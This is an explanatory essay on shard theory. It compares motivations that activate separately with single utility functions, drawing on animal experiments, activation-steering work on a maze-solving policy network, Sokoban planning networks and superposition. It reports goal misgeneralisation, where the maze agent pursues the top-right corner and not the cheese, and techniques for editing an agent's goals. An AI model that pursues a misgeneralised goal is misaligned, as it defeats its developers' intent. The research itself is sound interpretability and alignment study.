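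A utility maximiser can also save some effort. If none of its available plans affects how many cookies it gets, the cookie term is the same for all of them and it can leave the term out. The on-sight agent also leaves the term out when the bakery is round the corner and the term would change the decision. An agent shows that it has shards only when it leaves out a term that would change the decision.

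Kwa called it premature to define an agent with shards as one whose motivations have a compositional representation. Nobody knows much about the motivational structure of humans or of future AI systems, so Kwa suggested that researchers study models and form their definitions along the way. Kwa also thought it might well be possible to steer an agent's motivations even if they were nothing like compositional. The two approaches can classify the same agent differently. An on-sight agent that stored its two weights in a tangled code like the second cleaning robot's would show all of Kwa's signs but fail Turner's test.

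### Hunger as a weight

For people and other animals, the question becomes whether brains store separate values for food, water and so on, and reweight them. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that they do. In their model an animal learns a value function Vᵢ(x) for each type of reward, which gives how much of that reward to expect from situation x onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The animal then combines these values using weights mᵢ that reflect its present needs:

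V(x) = Σ mᵢ · Vᵢ(x)

If the weights never change, the result is an ordinary value function for the combined reward, and the animal is a summing agent. If the animal becomes hungry, the weight on food rises, and every situation that leads to food becomes more attractive at once, without new learning.

An experiment with rats suggests that something like this happens. The rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and another a very unpleasant salt solution. After an injection that mimicked severe salt deprivation, a state they had never experienced, they immediately approached the salt lever. A standard learner would have kept avoiding it until it had tasted the salt again and found it rewarding. In the model, the lever's salt value stays the same, but the weight on that value changes from negative to positive.

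Millidge and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey that saw pictures that predicted juice or banana. Dopamine neurons are thought to signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If the brain computed only one such difference, neurons that responded strongly to pictures predicting a lot of juice should also have responded strongly to pictures predicting a lot of banana. The correlation was close to zero, and the responses of 7 neurons depended significantly on the type of reward. Most of the neurons carried a mixture of the two signals. This is compatible with Turner's definition, which is about directions in a network's activity and doesn't require a separate neuron for each want. But 19 neurons from one monkey are weak evidence, as Millidge and colleagues acknowledge.

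Separately learned values can also add up to the wrong answer. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) describes an agent that can turn left or right and gives two juices equal weight. Adding half of the best value for each juice gives 5 for both turns, although the left turn is really worth 3.5 and the right turn 4.5. This would happen if, say, turning left led to a choice between 7 units of the first juice and 3 of the second, and turning right led to a choice between 1 unit of the first and 9 of the second. The total is too high because the agent can have only one of the juices, but each juice's value is calculated as if the agent will later do whatever is best for that juice alone.

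Such an agent would turn left half the time, whereas a maximiser of the averaged reward would always turn right. Values that are all calculated for the animal's actual behaviour, as in Reward Bases, add up correctly, but Mahajan and Seymour point out that while the agent pursues one juice, its behaviour is bad for getting the other, and its estimate of the other juice's value deteriorates. Their own learning rule penalises departures from a default way of acting, which allows separately learned values to combine into the best policy for a suitably combined reward. An agent using this rule behaves like a maximiser of that combined reward, although it still stores two sets of values.

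### Two shards, or one utility function that includes hunger?

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the same animal as having a single aim, which is to keep its body near certain set points. They measure how far it is from them with one number, the drive:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of food, water or another quantity, and hᵢ* is its ideal level. The exponents n and m control how needs combine (this m is not one of the weights in Reward Bases). The reward for eating or drinking is how much it lowers the drive. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that discounts the future and maximises this reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the ideal levels. On this view, hunger is part of the animal's situation, just as its location is.

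A sum of values weighted by hunger and thirst is also a single function of the animal's surroundings, hunger and thirst, so both descriptions are mathematically possible. But the drive model and Reward Bases make different predictions. In the drive model with n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of food and has enough water has a drive of √81 = 9. Eating one unit lowers the drive to √16 = 4, so the food is worth 5. If the animal is also 2 units short of water, the same food lowers the drive only from √97 to √32 and is worth about 4.2. Experiments also find that thirst makes food less rewarding, whereas in Reward Bases thirst has no effect on the value of food. To that extent, real wants aren't exactly compositional, since what food contributes depends on how thirsty the animal is.

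By contrast, the salt experiment hints at separate motivations. An animal that had learned one value function over its surroundings and bodily state would have had no experience of salt deprivation to learn from, and Millidge and colleagues argue that it might need several tastes of salt before it changed its behaviour. But a rat that knew which lever brought salt, and that it now needed some, could work out what to do without storing a separate value for salt. Fish provide another hint of separate, history-dependent motivations. Their preference for a stimulus over an equally palatable alternative is stronger if they first met the stimulus when hungry than if they first met it when full. This is hard to explain with a utility function that contains only food and hunger, but would be expected if past reinforcement built the preference.

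Foresight might be the best test of the difference. An agent whose utility function covers its future thirst will pack water for a desert walk even if it isn't thirsty when it sets out, while an agent that weights everything by its present needs won't. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so their bodies had learned to counteract the cooling before it began. This may be a reflex rather than anything like a want. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals could also learn to press a lever for warmth in response to a cue that precedes cold, which would be better evidence of foresight.

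People pack water before they are thirsty, but they also buy too much food when they shop hungry. Perhaps human motivation consists partly of weights that change with need and partly of the ability to anticipate those changes.

### Can both wants be active at once?

Turner's example requires that wanting food and wanting to see one's parents can be active at the same time. Many accounts of motivation emphasise competition instead. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) presents a theory in which rewards compete to determine what the animal does. In this theory, hunger and satiety adjust the strength of rewards, which must be on a similar scale so that each sometimes wins.

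Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied this competition in mice that were both hungry and thirsty, in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*. In each trial, a mouse could lick one spout for liquid food or another for water, but not both. The mice made the same choice many times in a row, then suddenly switched. They did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, or alternate to keep the two in balance. When hunger and thirst were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Its last choice also predicted the next one better than the strength of its needs did.

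Recordings from across the brain showed that about a fifth of neurons carried information about the next choice before the mouse knew a trial was coming. Together these neurons formed a persistent state that leaned towards either food or water. When the researchers used light to activate thirst neurons, the state moved on average towards water, but in some trials it didn't move noticeably. In separate behavioural tests, hungry mice that had switched to water kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

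The mouse's hunger and thirst may be independent even though its goals exclude each other. The goals seem to work like the cleaning robot's first pair of habits, where driving to the dock turns off following the wall. However, Richman and colleagues defined the goal state as a position on a line from food to water, which can't represent both wants as fully on. Their mathematical model does keep hunger and thirst as separate quantities, each of which deepens its own valley in a landscape through which the goal state drifts. The task also ruled out compromise, because no option served both needs.

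Research on the cortex leaves a similar gap. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that brains represent the same thing differently under different goals. When monkeys judged either the colour or the movement of the same dots, responses in their prefrontal cortex depended on which they were judging. In people, the codes for one stimulus under two tasks can be perpendicular. When people imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire, their brain activity tracked how useful each object was for the current purpose. This fits the idea that motivation depends on context. But the experimenters assigned one goal at a time, so these studies can't show whether two goals have separate codes when both are active. The paper also cites findings that people adjust their choices to balance several goals, but those findings are about behaviour rather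 than neural codes.

Other critics, who are interested in neuroscience, object that shard theory neglects top-down control. It describes conditioning well, but people can also decide to go on a diet, direct their attention accordingly and reach for water instead of juice. They take many of their long-term plans from other people, not from rewards of their own. Defenders can reply that the diet is itself a sophisticated shard that steers the person away from the sweet shop. This reply explains little if any influence on behaviour can be a shard, but Turner's definition gives it some content by requiring that shards can activate independently. A diet could work in two ways, and most dieters would probably report some of each. If it keeps the person out of the shop, the desire for sweets could still become active at the sight of sweets, so the two circuits are independent. If it suppresses the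 desire even when the sweets are in view, one circuit turns off the other, so they are not independent.

### Dogs and diamonds

The contrast between shards and utility functions may also be temporary. Turner expected many kinds of agents with shards to end up maximising expected utility, but thought this a fairly mild claim. Turner's example was someone who cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. At work, the dog-shard makes this person daydream about dogs, and the work suffers. Suppose that a distracted week yields 3 diamonds and 3 days with the dogs, and an undistracted one yields 5 of each. Both shards then favour some way of deciding that stops them from interfering with each other.

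For Turner, a utility function is a rule of thumb that the agent makes for its own use, to decide efficiently in the situations it expects to meet. The agent wouldn't adopt a function if it could foresee that maximising it would fill the universe with tiny objects that only technically counted as dogs and diamonds, because its existing shards would weigh against that result. It also wouldn't spend much effort working out what to do in bizarre situations it never expected to face.

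The questioner objected that an explicit utility function that fully represented both values would guarantee that the shards never interfered with each other, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier to merge with similar agents. They added that shards that aren't very clever might choose a bad function by mistake, and that competition might push AI systems into becoming maximisers before they were ready. Turner's argument depends on the agent foreseeing the bad results, so it offers little reassurance about results the agent doesn't foresee.

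Whether such an agent still has shards depends on what happens to the old circuits. If the person consults the utility function when planning the week but is still drawn to a passing dog, and would abandon the function if following it meant doing something horrible, the dog and diamond circuits can still activate separately, so the agent has shards as well as a useful rule. If the function determines every decision and the old circuits disappear, dogs and diamonds remain only as two terms with fixed weights, and the agent has become a summing agent. By Turner's definition it no longer has shards, even if every term in its utility function began as one.

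## The maze-solving network as the main example

Turner's definition grew out of experiments on a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes to find cheese. Turner's team at MATS published the results in 2023, first in forum posts and then in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues). Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to study goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those in its training.

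The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of the four directions and for staying put. It has 3.5 million weights, no memory of earlier steps, and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. After 200 million steps in 100,000 different mazes, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time. Langosco and colleagues also trained 14 similar networks with the cheese placed in blocks of other sizes, from a single square to 15×15.

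### Cheese or corner

When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In a few mazes it does neither and stops well below the corner. Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In these mazes, the cheese was outside the top-right block, and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a square the researchers called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes.

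The mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was further from the corner, more steps from the decision square, or further from the decision square in a straight line. Together, these three distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

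For shard theory, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square is the most interesting of the three. An agent that maximises discounted reward should care how many steps away the cheese is, but not how close it is in a straight line through walls. Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began. The evidence for it is rather weak, though. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did not reduce accuracy, and across 13 of Langosco's networks its coefficient was zero three times and had the wrong sign once. The coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner had the expected sign in all 13.

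A mouse with a cheese shard that activates most strongly near the corner would behave like this, but so would a maximiser whose utility function values cheese more highly there. Each maze also contributed only one choice, so we can't tell from these statistics whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves, as the on-sight agent's did near the bakery. Evidence for shards therefore had to come from examining the inside of the network.

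### The cheese vector

The network has a 128-channel layer about halfway through, after the first residual block of the second of its three main blocks. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers, so the layer's activation vector has 32,768 entries. Each grid roughly maps onto the picture of the maze.

To make a cheese vector, the team ran the network twice with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the second activation vector from the first. For a layer with only two entries, activations of (2, 5) with cheese and (1, 1) without would give a cheese vector of (1, 4). The team subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every square the mouse visited. At the starting square, this is bound to make the network act as if there were no cheese. At other squares, the same result isn't guaranteed because the network receives a different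 picture.

The intervention still worked, reducing the median probability of moving towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 at the decision squares of 100 mazes. As a control, the team added random numbers of a similar size in one maze, and the mouse's moves became incoherent.

Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, although it should have drawn the mouse more strongly to cheese if the vector represented a general desire for it. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, suggested that the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would only repeat what the network had already detected. If so, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in about the same place, and the team found that the cheese could be at most about two squares away. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same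 effect on the mouse as deleting the cheese from the picture, though in a few it didn't.

The team tried every available layer and picked the one with interesting results, so the effect may be much weaker elsewhere. But Turner reported in *Maze-solving agents* (2023) that the effect appeared in every one of Langosco's networks that ever went out of its way for cheese, though not very clearly in the one trained with a 2×2 block.

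### Channel 55

Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector changed and found that channel 55 held positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. The team identified eleven such channels by eye among the 128. The cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6 in channel 55. When the team set a single entry elsewhere in the grid to 5.5, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

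To check what the eleven channels respond to, the team replaced their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels affect the mouse only through the cheese's location, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40 per cent when it wasn't. A second measure, the average change in the move probabilities over all squares of 30 mazes, showed a smaller gap, with 0.88 per cent for the same cheese location and 1.26 per cent for a random one. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Turner called these figures a bit weaker than expected in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the forum post that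 preceded the paper.

Mini and colleagues also measured how well they could send the mouse to each square of a maze with no cheese in it. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t moves on the direct route:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. On a ten-move route, these scores correspond to about a 1.3 and 2.6 per cent chance of making no wrong moves, though the mouse can still reach the target after a wrong move. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top right. A member of the team guessed offhand that retargeting would succeed about half the time for the top-left corner and 14 per cent of the time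 for the bottom-right.

One reader of the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation rather than just the network's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese. By that definition, changing where the network locates the cheese changes the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations, and that seeing this will feel strange the first few times. The reader agreed with this point but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans.

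The mouse offers a natural version of the test proposed for the cleaning robot, which was to show it crumbs when its bin is full. The mouse often ignores cheese, and it sometimes ignores an edited entry in channel 55 too, even when the entry is set to 5.5, about nine times the normal value. A strong signal in this channel is therefore not enough to make the mouse go anywhere, as expected if the channel signals location and something later in the network determines whether the mouse acts on it. Similarly, each cheese channel seemed to Grietzer to be a perceptual gate to a slightly different computation, which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

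### The top-right vector

A colleague told Turner that if adding and subtracting vectors was such a good way to edit a network's goals, the maze network should have more than one such vector. Turner had already looked for others without success, but now tried an idea based on Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the corner when an open route leads all the way to it. Turner ran the network on the original maze and on a version with such a route, with the mouse at the start and the cheese in the same place in both, and took the difference in activations at the same layer as before.

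Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner at the decision squares of 100 mazes, while subtracting it had little effect. Adding larger multiples only sometimes strengthened the effect, and very large ones made the mouse's moves incoherent.

| | Cheese vector | Top-right vector |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting it | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese | Little effect |
| Adding it | Little effect | Stronger pull to the corner |
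| Using it in another maze | Works if the cheese is in nearly the same place | Often works |

When Turner added the top-right vector from a small maze in a large one, the mouse sometimes went to the middle of the large maze. A small maze sits in the middle of the picture with walls around it, so its top-right corner is near the centre. Perhaps the top-right vector, like the cheese vector, represents something at a particular place, in this case the furthest point the mouse can reach.

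### Both vectors at once

The team also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. Turner described the effects as roughly additive. Mini and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the two vectors sometimes don't interfere destructively, and they illustrated this with a single maze. A commenter on Turner's post proposed a proper test. Let h be the layer's activations, c the cheese vector, r the top-right vector and f the next few layers of the network, and define

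D(s, t) = f(h + s·c + t·r) − f(h)

The effects add if D(s, t) = D(s, 0) + D(0, t). The commenter was puzzled that Turner's results seemed to change abruptly at s = 0 and t = 0, where subtracting turns into adding. The paper doesn't include this test.

Even if the effects of subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector were perfectly additive, that would be little evidence of independence, because both changes favour the corner over the cheese. If the circuits were independent, it should be possible to produce four states: both motives, the corner alone, the cheese alone, and neither. The unmodified mouse has both motives, and subtracting the cheese vector leaves it with the corner alone. To produce the other two states, the team would have had to switch off the pull to the corner, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't do that.

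Mini and colleagues didn't report the angle between the two vectors either, but a right angle would not have shown much. In a convolutional network, information spreads only a short way with each layer. By the middle layer of this network, the cheese can affect at most a 10×10 patch of each 16×16 channel. If the cheese is far from the corner, the cheese vector and the top-right vector have no non-zero entries in common, so they are perpendicular because the cheese and the corner are in different parts of the picture. For the same reason, adding cheese to the maze changes this layer in the same way whether or not there is an open route to the corner. This satisfies the formula for a compositional code, but so would any two distant objects in the picture, including two that don't influence where the mouse goes.

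### A goal, a perception or a weight

Commenters on Turner's post offered two other readings of the top-right vector. One was that it changes what the network perceives but not its values. Suppose the mouse maximises a single utility function, x + y, plus 10 if it finds the cheese, where x and y are its distances from the left and bottom edges. If the furthest reachable square scores 30 and the cheese is on a square where x + y = 22, reaching the cheese scores 32, so the mouse goes for it. Adding the vector would create the illusion of an open route to a square that scores 36, so the mouse would head for the corner instead. Subtracting the vector where there is no such route would remove nothing, which would explain the asymmetry between adding and subtracting. The function would also explain why the mouse prefers cheese near the corner, since x + y is higher there. The commenter called this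 model over-simplified, and it leaves out the effect of the number of steps, but it shows that a maximiser of one utility function could respond to both vectors much as the real mouse does.

On the other reading, the vector sets how much weight the network gives to circuits it already has. This would explain why it transfers between mazes, as the circuits would still work out the route for each maze. It would also suit Turner's definition, because the example of the agents at the ice cream van suggested that independent activation is about the weights of an agent's wants. But the vector might raise the corner's weight and lower the cheese's at the same time, in which case the two motives would not vary independently. At a decision square, this would look the same as raising the corner's weight alone, because making the mouse more likely to head for the corner makes its other moves less likely.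 A fork where one branch leads to the cheese and another to a dead end would be a better test. If adding the vector made the mouse less likely to choose the cheese there, it would be lowering the weight on cheese.

One commenter suggested making the same edits at a later layer, closer to the mouse's choice of move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a July 2023 study of the same network, examined a later layer but didn't use the two vectors. In the last convolutional layer, it found one channel that pushes the mouse up (121) and another that pushes it right (73). These directions led to the cheese in training, but when the cheese is elsewhere, the channels often favour the route to the corner. When the mouse was on a decision square and channel 73 was very active, the mouse went right 98 per cent of the time, whether or not the cheese was in the training block.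 The cheese was to the right in 98 per cent of the mazes where it was in the training block and 33 per cent of those where it was not.

The study also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. The mouse then found the cheese in 52 per cent of mazes instead of 40. So this late in the network, a single channel can contribute to seeking both the cheese and the corner. One could describe the mouse as having an up-shard and a right-shard, which recalls Turner's early example of an agent with a part that simply pushes it to the right.

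The experiments therefore support only part of the definition. They show that some of the network's activity steers the mouse towards cheese, and that an experimenter can remove this influence while the mouse still finds its way to the corner. They don't locate a circuit for the corner, which Mini and colleagues never claimed to have done, or show that anyone can switch off such a circuit while cheese still influences the mouse. They also leave open whether the edited activity is motivational or perceptual. *Exploring shard-like behavior* later examined whether cheese influences a maze-solving mouse only within a certain area around it. It appeared in September 2024, four months after Turner's definition, and still described the mechanistic definition of a shard as an open question.

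### The argument over DreamerV3

Some readers thought the network was too weak to reveal much about more capable agents. One predicted that as agents improve, "it is trying to find the cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description than a list of shards, and that this will happen at or even below human-level ability. Turner disagreed and offered to bet. Turner thought the network was strong enough for its task, since a version with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time. Turner also thought that agents with shards can choose actions for their consequences without searching for whatever maximises one fixed function.

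The critic suggested repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model of the world and a network that chooses actions. The critic expected it to learn faster and to find the cheese more often than the original mouse, which had succeeded in 69 per cent of the team's first set of test mazes. They offered even odds that it would exceed 90 per cent, and put the chance of exceeding 99 per cent at about one in five. Turner, who hadn't studied the algorithm, gave no odds, but would have been somewhat surprised by more than 90 per cent and very surprised by more than 99.

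The critic also predicted that a small change to training, such as sometimes putting the cheese at the bottom right, would produce a mouse that nearly always finds it. Turner doubted this for many small changes, because even the network trained with a 15×15 block sometimes went to the top right. But Turner thought that scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares of the maze might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

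Nobody seems to have run the DreamerV3 experiment. A low score would count against the critic's prediction, but a score of 99 per cent wouldn't show that the agent has no shards. If it always reaches the cheese, its motives never visibly conflict, but it could still have separate circuits for approaching cheese and for going up and right.

### Networks that plan

If any trained network has a single goal, it seems likely to be one that plans ahead. Turner thought that search was very awkward for a deep convolutional network like the mouse's. Search is easier for a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead-ends* describes one that appears to solve mazes by blocking off dead ends until only the route is left. However, it learned to draw the route between two given points, so its task involved no choice of goals.

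A better comparison is Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement on an 8×8 board with four boxes. The network had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure, but it could carry out three rounds of computation before each move.

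Bush and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict, from the 32 activations at a square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They trained similar decoders for the agent's own movements. Both did far better than decoders that received the board itself. Together, the predictions for all squares form routes from boxes to targets, and the network extends these routes from both ends at once. In one example, it started on an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also make the agent form and carry out a different plan by changing the activations that represent plans.

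Extra computation helps such a network solve more puzzles. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that showing the network the first position ten times before it moves raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7 per cent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the network's plan drives its behaviour, but that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. It therefore isn't quite the learned optimiser that Turner contrasted with shards, though it may still be searching with some other rule of thumb.

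A network that plans can still have more than one goal. A mouse that wanted both the cheese and the corner could plan a route to each. The Sokoban network was rewarded for the same thing wherever the boxes and targets were, so its training gave it little chance to reveal a second motive. For a fair comparison with the mouse, researchers could train a Sokoban network with the targets always in one part of the board, then test it with the targets elsewhere.

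Under a literal reading of Turner's definition, the Sokoban network might contain dozens of shards, as could the robot with separate codes for crumbs on the left and right. The activity that represents "push the box on this square left" steers the agent, has its own place in the layer, and can be on or off regardless of the plan for a distant box. But the push is only a step in a plan, and the definition doesn't distinguish such a step from the motive behind it.

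## Why exact composition limits the number of shards

The other fault Turner admitted concerns how many shards a network can have. Turner reasoned that if a network represents activation contexts compositionally, the directions for different shards must be perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, would have at most d_model shards, where d_model is the number of dimensions in the activation vector that its layers pass along. Turner called this conclusion plainly false.

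The middle step is sound. If a mixture of perpendicular vectors added up to zero, its dot product with each vector would show that the vector's share was zero. So no vector is a mixture of the others, and each uses up a dimension. In the cleaning robot's three-entry layer, (0.8, −0.6, 0) is perpendicular to both the dock direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the crumb direction (0, 0, 1), but no fourth direction is perpendicular to all three. *The Physics of Representations*, a chapter on the theory of deep learning, gives the same limit for features that a network must keep perfectly distinct. Guha (2026) reports in *Representational Capacity* that typical language models have widths of 768 to 8,192, so Turner's argument would allow them a few thousand shards at most.

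### Right angles are not necessary

The first step asks for too much. Composition requires a fixed direction for each circuit, but it doesn't restrict the angle between the directions. Suppose that the dock direction is v₁ = (1, 0) and the crumb direction is v₂ = (1, 1)/√2, which are 45 degrees apart. With strengths a and b, the layer holds

h = a·v₁ + b·v₂ = (a + b/√2, b/√2)

If a later layer takes the dot product of h with v₁, it gets a + 0.71b, so crumbs alone would register as a fairly strong pull towards the dock. But the layer can recover a and b exactly by using other vectors. The dot product of h with r₁ = (1, −1) is a, and with r₂ = (0, √2) it is b. This works because r₁ is perpendicular to v₂ and r₂ to v₁.

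Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a similar example with features for cats and happiness. They distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that a later layer uses to read it. Reading a feature exactly requires its reading vector to be perpendicular to the other features' representing vectors, but the representing vectors can be at almost any angle to one another.

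Perpendicular directions protect against noise. The vector r₁ has length √2, so it magnifies random noise by that factor. If the two directions were only 5 degrees apart, the reading vectors would need a length of about 11.5. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors must have length 1 and the reading errors shrink to zero, the directions become perpendicular. Training seems to bring the directions closer to perpendicular. In the image models that Uselis and colleagues examined, the directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel.

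### The cap without right angles

The limit is the same even if the directions aren't at right angles. Suppose that k shards have directions v₁ to v_k and reading vectors r₁ to r_k, and that each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own shard's direction and 0 with all the others. If v₃ were a mixture of v₁ and v₂, its dot product with r₃ would be 0 instead of 1. So no direction can be a mixture of the others. A d-dimensional space holds at most d such directions, so k is at most d, as Turner said.

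This argument assumes that any combination of shards may occur, that their strengths are exact real numbers, and that later layers read them linearly. For shards that are only on or off, the last assumption means that the decoders are linear. The limit on the number of shards still holds if we drop any one of these assumptions, but not if we drop any two.

| What changes | Why | More than d shards? |
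|---|---|---|
| Only one shard is active at a time | Each reading vector must still ignore every other direction | No |
| Shards are only on or off | There are more combinations than thresholds can separate | No |
| Readout can be nonlinear | Different strengths can produce the same vector | No |
| One at a time, only on or off | Thresholds can separate three directions in a plane | Yes |
| One at a time, nonlinear readout | Two shards can use opposite directions on a line | Yes |
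| Only on or off, nonlinear readout | One number can store two shards, as a + 2b | Yes |

For shards that are only on or off, the limit follows from a theorem by Uselis and colleagues. If linear decoders can recognise every concept in every combination, the space must have at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. In a plane, for example, each decoder's threshold is a straight line. Three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, which is too few for the eight combinations of three shards.

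Even if readout can be nonlinear, the activation vector can't uniquely determine the real-valued strengths of more than d shards. With more than d directions, some weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not all zero. If every shard starts at strength 0.5, adding a small multiple of these weights to the strengths leaves the activation vector unchanged, so no later layer could detect the difference.

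With on/off shards and nonlinear readout, two shards fit in a single dimension. Let h = a + 2b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The four states are then 0, 1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 1.5 recovers b, but no threshold recovers a, which is on at 1 and 3 and off at 0 and 2. A few artificial neurons can do it, though:

a = ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1) + 2·ReLU(h − 2)

Here ReLU(z), a standard operation in neural networks, is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The crumb circuit adds 2 to h whether or not the dock circuit is on, so this code satisfies the formula for composition exactly. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply Turner's cap, which also depends on how later layers read the code.

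### Superposition in small networks

Real networks probably get around the cap mostly because few of their features are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks at the AI company Anthropic. They generated artificial data with n features. In each example, a feature was 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list of features x into m numbers, where m was smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

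h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the network uses the same direction to read that feature. The vector b lets the network subtract a little from each reading to remove weak interference. Training minimised the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

In one experiment, networks had 5 dimensions in which to store 20 features, each 70 per cent as important as the one before. A network without the ReLU always stored the five most important features and ignored the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. When features were active less often, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The least important features overlapped first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

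How well a network can represent two equally important features in one dimension depends on how rarely they are active. Let each be active with probability p. The network can store one feature and always output the average value of the other, for an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. The reconstruction is then perfect unless both are active, and the expected error is p²/3. Storing both gives about one-twentieth of the error when the features are active 5 per cent of the time (0.0008 against 0.016), but four times the error when they are always active (0.33 against 0.08). Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly from one strategy to the other as features become rarer or their relative importance changes.

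### Three motives in a plane

The same thing can happen to a robot's motives. Suppose the cleaning robot has a third circuit, which makes it avoid stairs, but its layer has only two dimensions. It could place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5, so each active circuit lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength.

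| Active circuits | Activation vector | Readings (dock, crumbs, stairs) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Dock | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dock and crumbs | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one circuit active, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two active, the reading still shows which two, but each at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and the vector is the same as when none is active, so no readout could distinguish the two cases.

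A threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer in seven of the eight states, the most that three lines in a plane can separate. It fails when all three circuits are active, which happens on average only once in 8,000 steps if each is independently active 5 per cent of the time. Elhage and colleagues note that when features are rare and equally important, the state with all of them active is the best one to get wrong.

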